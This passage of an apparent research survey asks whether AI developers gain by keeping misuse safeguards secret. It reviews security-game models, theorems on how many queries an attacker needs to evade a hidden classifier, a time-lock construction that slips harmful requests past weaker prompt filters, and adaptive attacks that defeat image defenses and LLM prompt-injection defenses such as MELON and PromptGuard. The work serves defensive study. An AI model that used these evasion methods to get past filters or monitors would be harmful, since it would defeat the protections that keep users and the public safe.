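Attackers can check some safeguards much more easily than others. Anyone can test whether a model refuses a request, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell how many people review the company's alerts. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, models this by grouping together the defender's actions that outsiders can't tell apart. Over time the defender can earn a reputation for how often it acts from each group, but not for which action it picks within a group, so there it will pick whichever suits it best.

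Conitzer gives an example with four defender actions and two attacker responses. The first number in each cell is the defender's payoff.

| Defender's action | Response L | Response R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Action 1 is always best for the defender in the short run. If the attacker can observe nothing, the defender plays action 1, the attacker responds with R, and the defender gets 2. If the attacker can observe everything, the defender commits to playing actions 1 and 2 half the time each. The attacker is then willing to play L, and the defender gets 6.5.

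Now suppose the attacker can't tell action 1 from action 2, or action 3 from action 4. A promise to play action 2 isn't credible, because the defender would secretly play action 1 instead. The defender does best by splitting its play evenly between actions 1 and 4 while the attacker splits evenly between L and R, which gives the defender an average payoff of 3.5.

In Conitzer's model, extra observability never hurts the defender, because each new distinction the attacker can make lets the defender credibly promise something more. But the attacker learns only the long-run frequencies of the defender's actions, never the action chosen this time, and the model leaves out attackers who use what they learn to build a better attack. The result therefore doesn't prove that developers should publish everything.

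The size of the benefit is unpredictable. Conitzer constructed some games in which hiding one distinction from the attacker removes nearly all of the value of full observability, and others in which a single distinction provides nearly all of it. In simulations of random games, most of the benefit came once the attacker could tell two groups apart. Nobody has shown that AI safeguards resemble the random games, but if they do, a developer could get much of the deterrence by letting outsiders verify one important fact, such as that it investigates flagged accounts, while hiding how it does so.

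### Defenders who don't know what the attacker has seen

Developers rarely know whether a given attacker has read their documents. Korzhyk and colleagues model this uncertainty by assuming that the attacker sees the defender's mixed strategy with probability *p*_obs and otherwise sees nothing. The game is a Stackelberg game when *p*_obs is 1, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium when *p*_obs is 0. For values in between, the defender's best strategy may be neither the Stackelberg strategy nor a Nash equilibrium strategy.

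They also found that if the attacker strikes only one target, and a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, then every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. It remains an equilibrium strategy whatever *p*_obs is, so the defender doesn't need to know *p*_obs. Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport meet the coverage condition because each covers one place. Federal air marshals don't, because a marshal who flies out must also fly back, and so has to cover flights in pairs.

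One of their examples shows that a defender who can only cover targets in fixed groups may do worse when the attacker can't see the strategy. A single guard must either cover targets 1 and 2 together or go elsewhere, and an attack on target 2 is much worse for the defender than one on target 1. If the attacker can see the strategy, the defender covers the pair only half the time, which keeps target 1 attractive enough to draw the attack, and gets a payoff of 9.5. If the attacker can't see it, the defender covers the pair all the time, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2. Filters may have a similar problem, since a developer may be unable to make a classifier stricter about one topic without changing how it treats neighboring topics.

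The bundling seldom mattered in random games with one attack. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 games for each setting, and the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of them. It failed far more often with two or three simultaneous attacks. In one of their games, an attacker can hit two of three targets, and the defender loses 10 from an attack on the first target if it is guarded and 11 if it isn't. A defender whose strategy is visible guards that target two thirds of the time, purely to deter attacks on it, and loses 5 on average. When the strategy is hidden, guarding the first target doesn't deter attacks and reduces the loss by only 1, so the defender leaves it unguarded and loses 12.5.

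This second case is closer to AI misuse, where one attacker may hold many accounts and many attackers work at once. The advice to use the Stackelberg strategy whether or not attackers are watching is therefore less reliable for a model developer than for the airport police. When that advice fails, secrecy may be the worse mistake.

*Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) models an attacker who watches only a fixed number of draws from the defender's randomized strategy, updates a prior belief by Bayes' rule and then attacks. An extra observation doesn't always help the attacker. In a zero-sum game with two targets worth 1 and 0.99 and one guard, the defender's best average payoff rises from −0.497 if the attacker watches once to −0.469 if the attacker watches twice.

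A single observation always makes one target look better guarded, so the attacker goes to the other, and the defender has to guard both about equally. After two observations, the attacker has often seen each target guarded once, considers them equally protected, and attacks the slightly more valuable one, so the defender can concentrate its forces there. An and colleagues warn that a plan this finely tuned could backfire badly if the defender has misjudged the number of observations. The result is interesting, but a developer would be unwise to publish two past draws in the hope of exploiting it.

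### When the draw leaks

In all of these models, the draw stays hidden until the attack. In *Security Games with Information Leakage*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) ask what happens if the attacker sees part of the draw in time to use it, for example by noticing on the way whether a particular target has a guard.

They use a zero-sum game with two guards and four targets. The defender gets 1 for a guarded attack on targets 1 or 2 and −2 for an unguarded one. For targets 3 and 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1. Without a leak, the defender's best plan guards targets 1 and 2 two thirds of the time each and targets 3 and 4 one third of the time each, for an average payoff of 0. Suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard. If the defender always guards 1 with 2, and 3 with 4, the attacker learns where both guards are, and the average payoff falls to −4/3. Varying the pairs while keeping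 each target's odds the same improves it to −8/9. The best plan against this leak yields −1/3.

That best plan guards target 1 all the time. The attacker still sees the target's status but learns nothing from it, because it never changes. The same reasoning applies to the two filters. Suppose that, with probability *q*, the attacker learns which filter was drawn, perhaps because one takes noticeably longer to answer. Under the coin toss, the attacker then succeeds with probability 0.35 + 0.20*q*. When *q* is above 0.75, this exceeds 0.50, the attacker's chance against filter A alone, so the developer should always run filter A. At lower values of *q*, the fair coin remains the best choice.

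Xu and colleagues also proved that a key step in computing the best plan is intractable in general, but manageable when only a few targets can leak. Developers who randomize should take a simpler practical step and make sure that refusals from every filter look alike and take equally long.

### Secrecy and deception as strategies

Some models let the defender choose whether to be secret instead of assuming secrecy. In Zhuang and Bier's *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (2011), the defender moves first and can disclose correct information, incorrect information or none. Their earlier paper, *Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland‐Security Resource Allocation* (2010), collects the arguments for disclosing incorrect information or none.

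Secrecy can help more here than in the coin-toss game because the defender also has private information, such as how good its defenses are, which a defensive measure can reveal. If a developer announces that it is urgently retraining its virology filter, attackers learn that the current filter is probably weak and can try to exploit it until the new one is ready. Staying silent during the retraining protects the developer even against attackers who reason perfectly, as long as they can't distinguish this silence from its usual silence.

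Deception can work even better for a while. In the filter example, a developer that announces B and runs A holds the attackers' success rate to 0.10 as long as they think the announcement is more likely true than false, because attack *a* then remains their better choice.

Attackers can change their minds based on what they see, though. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker-defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2009) extended the choice over several periods and let attackers update their beliefs twice, after the defender's signal and after the result of any attack. Suppose an attacker is 90% sure that the developer is running filter B. Attack *a* fails 90% of the time against A but only 40% of the time against B, so each failure multiplies the odds in favor of B by 4/9. The attacker's confidence in B drops to 80%, then 64%, then 44%. After three failures,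 the attacker switches to attack *b*, which gets past filter A half the time.

So attackers would still believe the lie after three failed attempts. Against a terrorist group that can mount one attack in several years, the lie could protect the defender for many years, but an attacker on a chatbot might make three attempts in a minute. A developer caught lying would also find it harder to deter anyone with later announcements, including truthful ones about tracing and bans, which help it most.

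### What fails to carry over to AI filters

The models assume that the defender knows what attackers want. Korzhyk and colleagues note that a defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs to calculate a Stackelberg strategy, while the attacker needs only to see the defender's strategy. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, drops this assumption and studies a defender who doesn't know the attacker's preferences but whose allocation the attacker can see. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015), in *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*, found that a government that moves first may spend too much on high-valued targets if it greatly underestimates how much terrorists value the targets. If it greatly overestimates this, it may leave low-valued targets undefended and suffer as a result.

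In the filter example, suppose attack *b* unlocks something three times as harmful as attack *a*, and attackers value it three times as much. A developer who doesn't know this publishes that it picks its filter with a fair coin. Attackers choose *b*, and the average harm per attempt is 0.35 × 3 = 1.05. Always running filter B, which looked like the worst option in the original table, would have reduced the harm to 0.6. AI developers face hobbyists, criminals and possibly governments at the same time, so they are likely to make mistakes of this kind whether they publish or not.

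The ease of repeated attempts is probably a bigger difference. The attacker in a security game strikes once, and An and colleagues assume that watching the defense takes resources, carries risk and is separate from the attack. Someone probing a filter watches and attacks with the same request. If the developer makes a new random draw for each request and failed attempts have no consequences, five independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success from 0.35 to 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 0.88, so the hidden draw usually delays the attacker by only a few requests.

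Hidden draws therefore need a penalty for failure. An attacker who keeps trying until something works can expect about 1.9 failures first (0.65/0.35). If each failure costs an account that takes $20 to replace, the total is about $37, which might discourage a casual attacker but not someone planning a serious crime. The developer could increase the penalty with identity checks or reports to the police. But most of the people a filter blocks may have done nothing wrong, whereas airport police who catch someone with a bomb can be fairly sure they have the right person. Harsher penalties would therefore also do more harm to honest users.

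The models' most problematic assumption is that everyone knows the list of attacks. The fair coin is optimal only because the table lists just two attacks. If a third attack, *c*, succeeds with probability 0.3 against filter A and 0.8 against filter B, the same coin lets it through 55% of the time. Running A with probability 0.75 would have kept every attack's success rate at or below 42.5%, but a developer can't choose those odds to counter an attack it doesn't know about.

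The possibility of new attacks also undermines the claim that publishing a defense does no harm. In a zero-sum game, disclosure can only help attackers choose among attacks they already have, and they gain nothing from choosing well against a good mixed strategy. With a real filter, a description of how it works may help someone invent attack *c*. The model treats the table as given, so it can't be used to estimate how much a published design speeds up that work. Researchers can measure that effect only by giving some attackers the description and withholding it from others.

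## Theorems on how long a hidden rule stays hidden

The game models assume that attackers know how well each attack works against each filter. Attackers who don't know this can find out by sending requests and noting which ones the filter blocks. Theorists measure a rule's secrecy by the number of queries an attacker needs to learn how to evade it.

Take a filter that gives each request a score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above a hidden threshold. An attacker who can write a request with any score starts at 0.5. If the filter blocks it, the threshold is below 0.5, and otherwise it is 0.5 or higher. Each answer halves the interval that could contain the threshold, so after ten queries the interval is 1/1,024 wide and the attacker knows the threshold to within 0.001. In general, narrowing an interval of width *G* to width *η* takes

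⌈log₂(*G*/*η*)⌉

queries. No other search does better in the worst case, as Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, point out. Ten more queries would locate the threshold to within a millionth, so a developer gains almost nothing by choosing a very precise number.

### From a known spam filter to a hidden one

Real filters weigh many features of a message. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game against a spammer who knows everything about the filter, including what it learned from its training data. The filter adds up a score for each feature, such as a word, and blocks the message if the total is too high. The spammer looks for the easiest set of changes that lowers the total enough to get the message through.

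Suppose a message is 5 points over the limit. Deleting the product's name would lower the score by 4 points but cost the spammer 3 in lost sales. Misspelling another word would lower it by 3 at a cost of 1, and adding an innocent word would lower it by 2 at a cost of 1. The spammer makes the last two changes if getting the message through is worth more than their total cost of 2. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that real spammers are unlikely to know this much, but thought each side could make a rough guess about the other.

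Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, removed the assumption. Their attacker knows which features the filter reads but not how it weighs them, and starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. The attacker can submit any other message and see whether the filter blocks it. If *x*ᵃ is the message the attacker would ideally send, sending *x* instead costs

*a*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢᵃ|,

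where *a*ᵢ is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit. The benchmark is the lowest cost of any message that the filter accepts. A family of filters is "ACRE *k*-learnable" (the letters stand for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some method always finds an accepted message costing at most *k* times this minimum. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and with the length of a description of the filter and the two starting messages.

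Lowd and Meek proved that linear filters with continuous features meet this definition for any *k* above 1. A linear filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The attacker starts with the blocked message and changes its features one at a time to match the accepted one. One of these changes must flip the filter's answer, which reveals a feature with nonzero weight. A binary search on that feature produces a message very close to the threshold. From there, the attacker measures how far each other feature has to move to flip the answer again. A feature that has to move twice as far has half the weight. The attacker then returns to the ideal message and changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Spreading the change over several features would never lower the cost, because both the filter and the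 cost are linear.

Features that are either present or absent, such as words, make the problem harder. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. But the attacker can succeed without knowing this. The attacker starts from an accepted message, undoes any change that turns out to be unnecessary, and replaces two changes with one wherever the filter still accepts the result. If every change is equally undesirable to the attacker, this process ends with at most twice as many changes as necessary.

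Lowd and Meek tried an improved version of this method on two types of filter trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median disguise changed 11% to 17% more words than the minimum needed, and the worst changed 50% more. Against the more resistant filter, an attacker who tried 23,000 dictionary words needed a median of 261,000 queries and changed a median of 23 words. With only 1,000 randomly chosen words to try, the medians were 23,000 queries and 31 words changed, so an attacker willing to change a few more words could avoid most of the queries. These medians exclude the runs in which the attacker never changed the filter's answer, which made up 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

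Some rules are much harder to discover. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that accepts only two messages. An attacker who starts with the worse of the two can find the better one only by luck or by trying an exponential number of messages. No company could sell a service with such a filter, because a useful filter has to accept nearly everything honest people send, which gives attackers far more ways to get through.

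### Getting past a rule without learning it

An attacker may be able to get past a hidden rule without working out what it is. Nelson and colleagues showed this for filters in which either the blocked region or the accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Mapping the boundary of such a region can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. But an attacker needs only a polynomial number to find an accepted message that is nearly as close as possible to the one they want to send, if distance is added up across features as in Lowd and Meek's formula.

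When the blocked region is convex, the attacker starts from the ideal message and tests changes of equal size, raising or lowering one feature at a time. If the filter blocks all of these, convexity guarantees that it also blocks every smaller change. If it accepts one, the attacker has a change of that size that gets past the filter. The attacker then repeats the test with smaller or larger changes. For a filter with 1,000 features, each round takes at most 2,000 queries. Seven rounds, or 14,000 queries, are enough to find a change within 10% of the smallest that gets through, if the attacker initially knew that smallest size only to within a factor of 1,000. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee this in fewer than 1,000 queries.

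The result changes dramatically if costs combine like straight-line distance instead of adding up. Any method that guarantees a disguise within a factor of 1 + *ε* of the cheapest then needs at least

((1 + *ε*)² / ((1 + *ε*)² − 1))^((*D* − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case, where *D* is the number of features. With 1,000 features, coming within a factor of two would take more than 10⁶² queries. This looks like excellent protection, but it applies only to attackers who insist on a nearly cheapest disguise. One who will settle for a disguise 32 times as costly as the cheapest needs only tens of thousands of queries. People looking for dangerous information are probably closer to the second kind, since a clumsy request is good enough if the model answers it usefully.

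### The price of opacity

Honest people also adapt to rules they can't see, and their mistakes can make a hidden rule less accurate than a published one. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, with lending as their main example.

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with 50 or more will repay. Anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points through tricks, such as opening extra credit cards, that don't affect whether they repay. A lender that publishes its rule can allow for this by requiring 60 points. Everyone who starts with at least 50 can then reach the 60 points needed and gets a loan, and nobody who starts below 50 can, so the lender makes no errors.

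Now suppose the lender keeps the bar secret and applicants wrongly conclude from their friends' experiences that it is 58. Those who start between 50 and 58 climb to 58 and stop. Those between 58 and 60 think they have already qualified. The lender rejects all 100 of these good applicants, although the guess was only two points off. If applicants believe the bar is 63, those between 50 and 53 think it is out of reach and don't try, so the lender wrongly rejects these 30.

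Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*),

where *f* is the lender's rule, *f̂* is the applicants' guess at it, and err is the share of applicants whom the lender misjudges after they have adapted to the rule or to their guess. The price is 0.10 in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

Secrecy can also reduce the lender's errors. If the lender sets the bar too low, at 55, applicants who start between 45 and 50 can reach it and get loans they won't repay. If applicants think the bar is 57, those between 45 and 47 give up, and secrecy removes 20 of the lender's 50 errors. Ghalme and colleagues proved that secrecy must increase errors overall if it changes the outcome for a share of applicants more than twice the published rule's error rate. Secrecy can correct only errors that the published rule would have made, so in that case more than half of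 the changed outcomes must be new errors.

They also measured the price on 20,222 loans from Prosper, a lending website, using simulated applicants who learned the rule from examples. The price was about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few decisions, and still about 4 points after 4,096. Applicants with few contacts on the site's social network had less to learn from. One applicant would have received a loan with her original details, but the lender had turned down all but one of her contacts. She changed her application to fit what she thought the rule was, and the lender rejected it.

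The price of opacity fits AI safeguards fairly well. A security analyst whose request fails without explanation may delete words that seem suspicious, split up the task or add a paragraph about its purpose, and any of these changes could make the request look more like misuse. But most chatbot users can see a refusal and try again, while a loan applicant may get only one decision. The comparison with loans is therefore closest for invisible safeguards, which give users no feedback to learn from.

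The definition also counts every error equally, and an AI developer may consider one missed attack worse than a thousand blocked homework questions. In the model of Ghalme and colleagues, every applicant whose outcome changes under secrecy would pass under the published rule and fails under the hidden one. A developer who worries mainly about attacks would therefore favor secrecy even when it added many errors, and honest users would be wrongly blocked. That reasoning assumes attackers get one try. If they keep probing until they know the rule, secrecy mostly turns away people who gave up early, many of whom are likely to be honest.

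### Publishing part of a rule

A developer can also publish an approximate rule. Suppose the lender in the example announces that the bar is somewhere between 59 and 61. Cautious applicants aim for 61, so only those who start between 50 and 51 think the bar is out of reach, and the lender wrongly rejects 10 people instead of 100. The announcement saves about six queries for someone who is systematically probing the rule, because six halvings would have narrowed the range from 100 points to less than two.

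This is encouraging for partial disclosure, but the example has only one hidden number. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a long document about a complicated filter could easily save an attacker thousands of queries. Broad descriptions of what a filter allows probably help honest users the most relative to how much they help attackers, and lists of borderline cases are likely to do worse by that measure.

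Ghalme and colleagues attribute the "price of opacity," the extra errors a lender makes when it hides its rule, to the lender no longer knowing how applicants will respond. If the lender knew that applicants believed the bar was 58, it could set the bar there and make 20 errors instead of 100. Ghalme and colleagues leave open how much a firm should reveal if it wants to stay partly opaque. They also mention parallel work by Bechavod and colleagues, in which separate groups learn different versions of a rule and the institution knows which version each group has learned. An AI developer has an advantage over the lender because it can watch how users reword blocked requests.

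### Filters that are weaker than the model

In all these results, the attacker gains something by learning about the filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that for some models, an attacker can defeat every prompt filter that uses much less computing than the model it guards, without learning anything about the filter. Developers have good reason to want such filters, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would need safeguards of its own.

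The proof uses time-lock puzzles. Their makers can create them quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of computing to solve them, even with many machines working in parallel. In the classic puzzle, the solver must find the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*, the product of two secret prime numbers *p* and *q*. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to start with *r* and square the result *t* times. The maker can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent with its remainder when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). With primes 5 and 11 and *t* = 10, the exponent falls from 1,024 to 24. Cryptographers believe, but haven't proved, that solvers have no similar shortcut.

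Ball and colleagues construct an attacker who locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices used to generate an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve it, so its ability to distinguish the prompt from an innocent one is barely better than guessing. The construction requires modifying the model, but the modified model behaves exactly like the original on almost all innocent prompts.

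Hiding the filter would not help, and publishing it would do no harm, because the attacker sends the same prompts whatever the filter's rules, weights and thresholds are, and needs no test queries. The theorem fixes the model and the attacker's method first, and then covers every filter below a certain limit on computing. Even a developer who knew exactly how the attack worked could not build a filter within that limit that reliably stopped it.

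The theorem's practical importance is less clear. It shows that such models exist, and the one in the proof was built to find and solve hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues concede that this is contrived, but argue that theoretical flaws often turn out to matter. Their example is a seemingly artificial weakness in Ethereum contracts that a thief used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That is a fair warning, but one example is weak evidence of how often this happens.

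The attacker must also know roughly what innocent prompts look like, which is easy to learn for a popular chatbot. A more important condition is that the filter has no access to the model's internals. The probe in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ does have access, so the theorem does not rule out the probe detecting a harmful request after the model has unlocked it.

Developers can also get around the result by checking the model's answers. Ball and colleagues prove that filters on answers can fail too, even if they use more computing than the model. The proof applies only where harmful answers are computationally indistinguishable from safe ones, so it doesn't cover clear instructions for making a poison.

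### Limits of the query counts

The safeguard classifiers on commercial models are neural networks, whose decision boundaries are generally neither linear nor convex. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes how Vorobeychik and Li extended Lowd and Meek's analysis to any efficiently learnable classifier. The extension would be bad for secrecy if it covered these safeguards, but training a classifier successfully in practice doesn't show that it meets the theoretical definition of efficiently learnable.

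The theorems also assume that attackers can set each feature directly. A person probing a language model has to write text, and can't easily tell how a change of wording affects the classifier's feature values. Nelson and colleagues list this difficulty among the obstacles a real attacker would face, along with noisy answers and incomplete knowledge of the features. These obstacles probably raise the number of queries an attack needs, but the universal jailbreaks of Davies and colleagues show that attacks are still possible.

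Converting a query count into time or money requires knowing how long each query takes and how much it costs. At one query per second, the 14,000 queries in the earlier example take about four hours. If monitoring limits an attacker to 100 queries a day, they take 140 days. If the developer closes an account after every 50 queries of this kind and a new account costs $20, the attacker needs 280 accounts, which cost $5,600. The ten queries that locate a single threshold would require only one account.

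Probing can also make an attacker's intentions easier to infer. Nelson and colleagues note this problem with their own searches, which start from the message the attacker wants to send. They set it aside because they wanted to analyze the best possible attack. A developer that monitors traffic in batches could look for many small variations on one blocked request, though it would also find honest users trying to get a legitimate question answered.

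The proofs assume that the filter stays the same while the attacker studies it. Changing the filter helps only if the change is large enough. Suppose an attacker has located a threshold to within 0.001, and the developer then moves it by up to 0.05 in either direction. The attacker must then search an interval about 0.1 wide, which takes seven queries, compared with ten for the first search. Lowd and Meek asked whether the knowledge needed to defeat a spam filter today would still be useful tomorrow, and left the question for later research.

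## Experiments comparing attackers who know the defense with those who do not

Most experiments that compare informed and uninformed attackers have used image classifiers. An attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for people to notice, and the model then misidentifies what it shows, for example mistaking a dog for a cat. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

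### Image defenses that beat only familiar attacks

By early 2018 researchers had published many defenses that withstood the standard attacks. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, suspected that a lot of them had only made the model's mistakes harder to find. They defined a model's obscurity to an attack as

*L* − *L̂*,

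where *L* is the model's average loss under the most damaging alterations allowed, and *L̂* is its average loss under the alterations that the attack actually finds. For example, a defense called PixelDefend cleans up each picture before classifying it. Under the strongest attack its designers had tried, the model got 25% of pictures wrong. Uesato and colleagues found an attack that raised this to about 90%, so the defense's obscurity to the earlier attack was at least 65 points.

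Knowing about the defense helped attackers most against a detector that flags statistically unusual pictures. When set to flag 1% of normal pictures by mistake, the detector caught 99.7% of attacks by an attacker unaware of it. An attacker who knew about it searched for pictures that would fool the classifier without being flagged, and the detector caught none of them.

Another defense, a filter that removes suspicious noise, had won a competition against more than 100 attackers who had no access to the model and didn't know which defense it used. A classifier with the same kind of filter kept 75% accuracy against an attack built on a copy without the filter. Its accuracy fell to zero when Uesato and colleagues attacked the filter and classifier together, so the protection depended on attackers not knowing about the filter.

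*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from one leading conference that their designers said would withstand attackers with white-box access. Such attackers normally calculate the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the model's error, and use it to refine the attack image step by step. Seven of the nine defenses relied on making that calculation fail. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient or calculated it another way, and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

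Some of these defenses made random choices, like the mixed strategies in the game models. Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know the probabilities but not which choice the defense would make, so the attacker looked for an alteration that fooled the model on average over many possible choices. Uesato and colleagues used the same approach on a defense that randomly resized and padded each picture, and cut its accuracy from 36% to about 1%. Choosing among filters at random protects a developer only if no single attack beats most of them.

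By 2020 nearly all designers were testing their defenses against adaptive attacks, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got past all 13 defenses they examined. They began each attack by reading the paper and source code for likely weaknesses. No single method worked on every defense, and they concluded that a person has to tailor each attack. This suggests that a description of the design helps an attacker, but the experiment can't show how much, because the attackers always had the weights too.

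The main exception was adversarial training, in which designers generate fresh attacks throughout training and teach the model to resist them. Uesato and colleagues attacked one such model with a second, different method, and only 0.2% of pictures fooled the model under this method but not under the usual one. The model still got about half the pictures wrong under attack, but its remaining protection didn't seem to depend on secrecy. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still works, though it reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures, scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

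### Taking knowledge away piece by piece

*The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) came closer to measuring the effect of each secret separately. SHIELD compresses different parts of a picture by random amounts, then takes a majority vote among four models trained on compressed pictures. The team, which included several of SHIELD's designers, attacked it with different amounts of knowledge. Attackers who lacked the weights used surrogates, which are models an attacker owns and uses in place of the hidden target. When not under attack, SHIELD classified 63.3% of the pictures correctly.

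| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack | Attacks that produced the exact label the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture of the models | 38.1% | 0% |
| Architecture and design of the defense | 21.4% | 0% |
| Everything, including the weights | 1.7% | 64.3% |

The attacker who knew the design lowered accuracy about 17 points more than the one who knew only the architecture, but more than half of that difference came from training extra surrogates, which takes computing power and not secret information. The attacker who knew the design had trained four surrogates, while the other had used a single ordinary model. With one surrogate, the attacker who knew the design brought accuracy down to only 30.3%. Learning the weights appears to have lowered accuracy by another 20 points.

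For misuse filters, the accuracy column is a better guide than the last column, which shows whether attackers could choose the label. A misuse filter has only two labels, so any mistake on a harmful request is the one the attacker wants. No attacker without the weights could choose the label. Hiding the weights also kept accuracy much higher than it was against attackers who had them, but accuracy still fell sharply.

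One part of SHIELD was secret by accident. The public code cropped each picture to its center during testing, and the original attacks hadn't allowed for this. Cornelius noticed that his altered pictures failed against the public version but worked against another version with the same settings. He traced the problem to the cropping in the code, which someone attacking a hosted service could not have done. The cropping accounted for a significant part of the robustness that the designers first reported.

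### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues brought adaptive evaluation to language models. Most of the 12 defenses they attacked are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or email that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Only two mainly target jailbreaks. The results are therefore partly indirect evidence about misuse safeguards, although a filter against injections works much like a filter against harmful requests.

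The defenses Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add to or mark up the text that the model reads. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a check on the assumption that the attacker doesn't know about it.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attack that seemed most likely to work against each defense. For one type of attack, they gave a model the methods section of the paper describing the defense, then trained it by rewarding successful attacks. For another, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts, using up to 800 queries per test case. They also used a gradient attack on the RPO defense and held a contest with $20,000 in prizes that drew more than 500 people.

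The table gives results for the rewriting attack when the agent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark. The medians include only cases where the attack eventually succeeded.

| Defense | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
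| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The other defenses did no better. Attack success against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. RPO failed 98% of the time, and Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel failed in every case tested. PIGuard resisted attacks best among the filters, but the agent using it completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

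Several advantages of the adaptive attacker contribute to the gap between the fixed and adaptive columns. The adaptive attacker made many attempts, saw the result of each one and, for the filters, saw the numerical score that a commercial service would normally hide. Only the MELON test separates the effect of knowing the defense from the effects of the other advantages. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same actions both times, the instructions it followed probably came from the document, and MELON raises an alarm.

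With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the fixed attack got past MELON 23% of the time. The rewriting attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defense, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Repeated attempts with feedback therefore added 53 percentage points, and knowing the design added another 19. About 15 of the 80 test cases resisted the uninformed search but not the informed one, so secrecy delayed the attacker by more than a few minutes in those cases. These results are for one defense on one model, and a longer search might have closed the gap.

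Nasr and colleagues didn't tell the human contestants that a defense might be running, but as a group the contestants still beat every challenge. Together they succeeded on all 29 test cases that both they and the automated rewriting attack had tried, while the automated attack succeeded on 69%. However, the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, which revealed far more than a refusal alone would. MELON still cut the share of successful entries in one challenge from 11.1% to 0.4%. In a challenge with PromptGuard, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so these percentages probably depend heavily on who entered and how often they tried.

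Tests like these measure the worst case, a capable attacker with ample resources, and don't show how often real attackers reach that level. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model. Twenty of them can carry out an adaptive attack that works 95% of the time, and the others copy old attacks that work 1% of the time. About 29 people succeed. If hiding the design lowers the skilled attackers' success rate to 76%, about 25 succeed. An adaptive test can provide the 95% and 76% success rates, but not the number of skilled attackers.

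### When attackers can guess the secret

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied the smallest possible secret, whether a model has a defense at all. Their attacker can't query the target, so the attacker alters a picture to fool a surrogate model and sends it once, hoping it fools the target too. They tested nine attacks using 181 models. Some classify CIFAR-10, tiny pictures in ten categories, and the rest classify ImageNet, larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

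Attackers generally did better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, undefended targets misclassified an average of 77% of the pictures made with undefended surrogates, but at most 28% of those made with defended ones. Defended targets misclassified an average of 15% of the pictures made with undefended surrogates and 19% to 21% of those made with defended ones. A more robust surrogate did not reliably produce better attacks, so an attacker who knew that the target had a defense didn't need to know how good it was.

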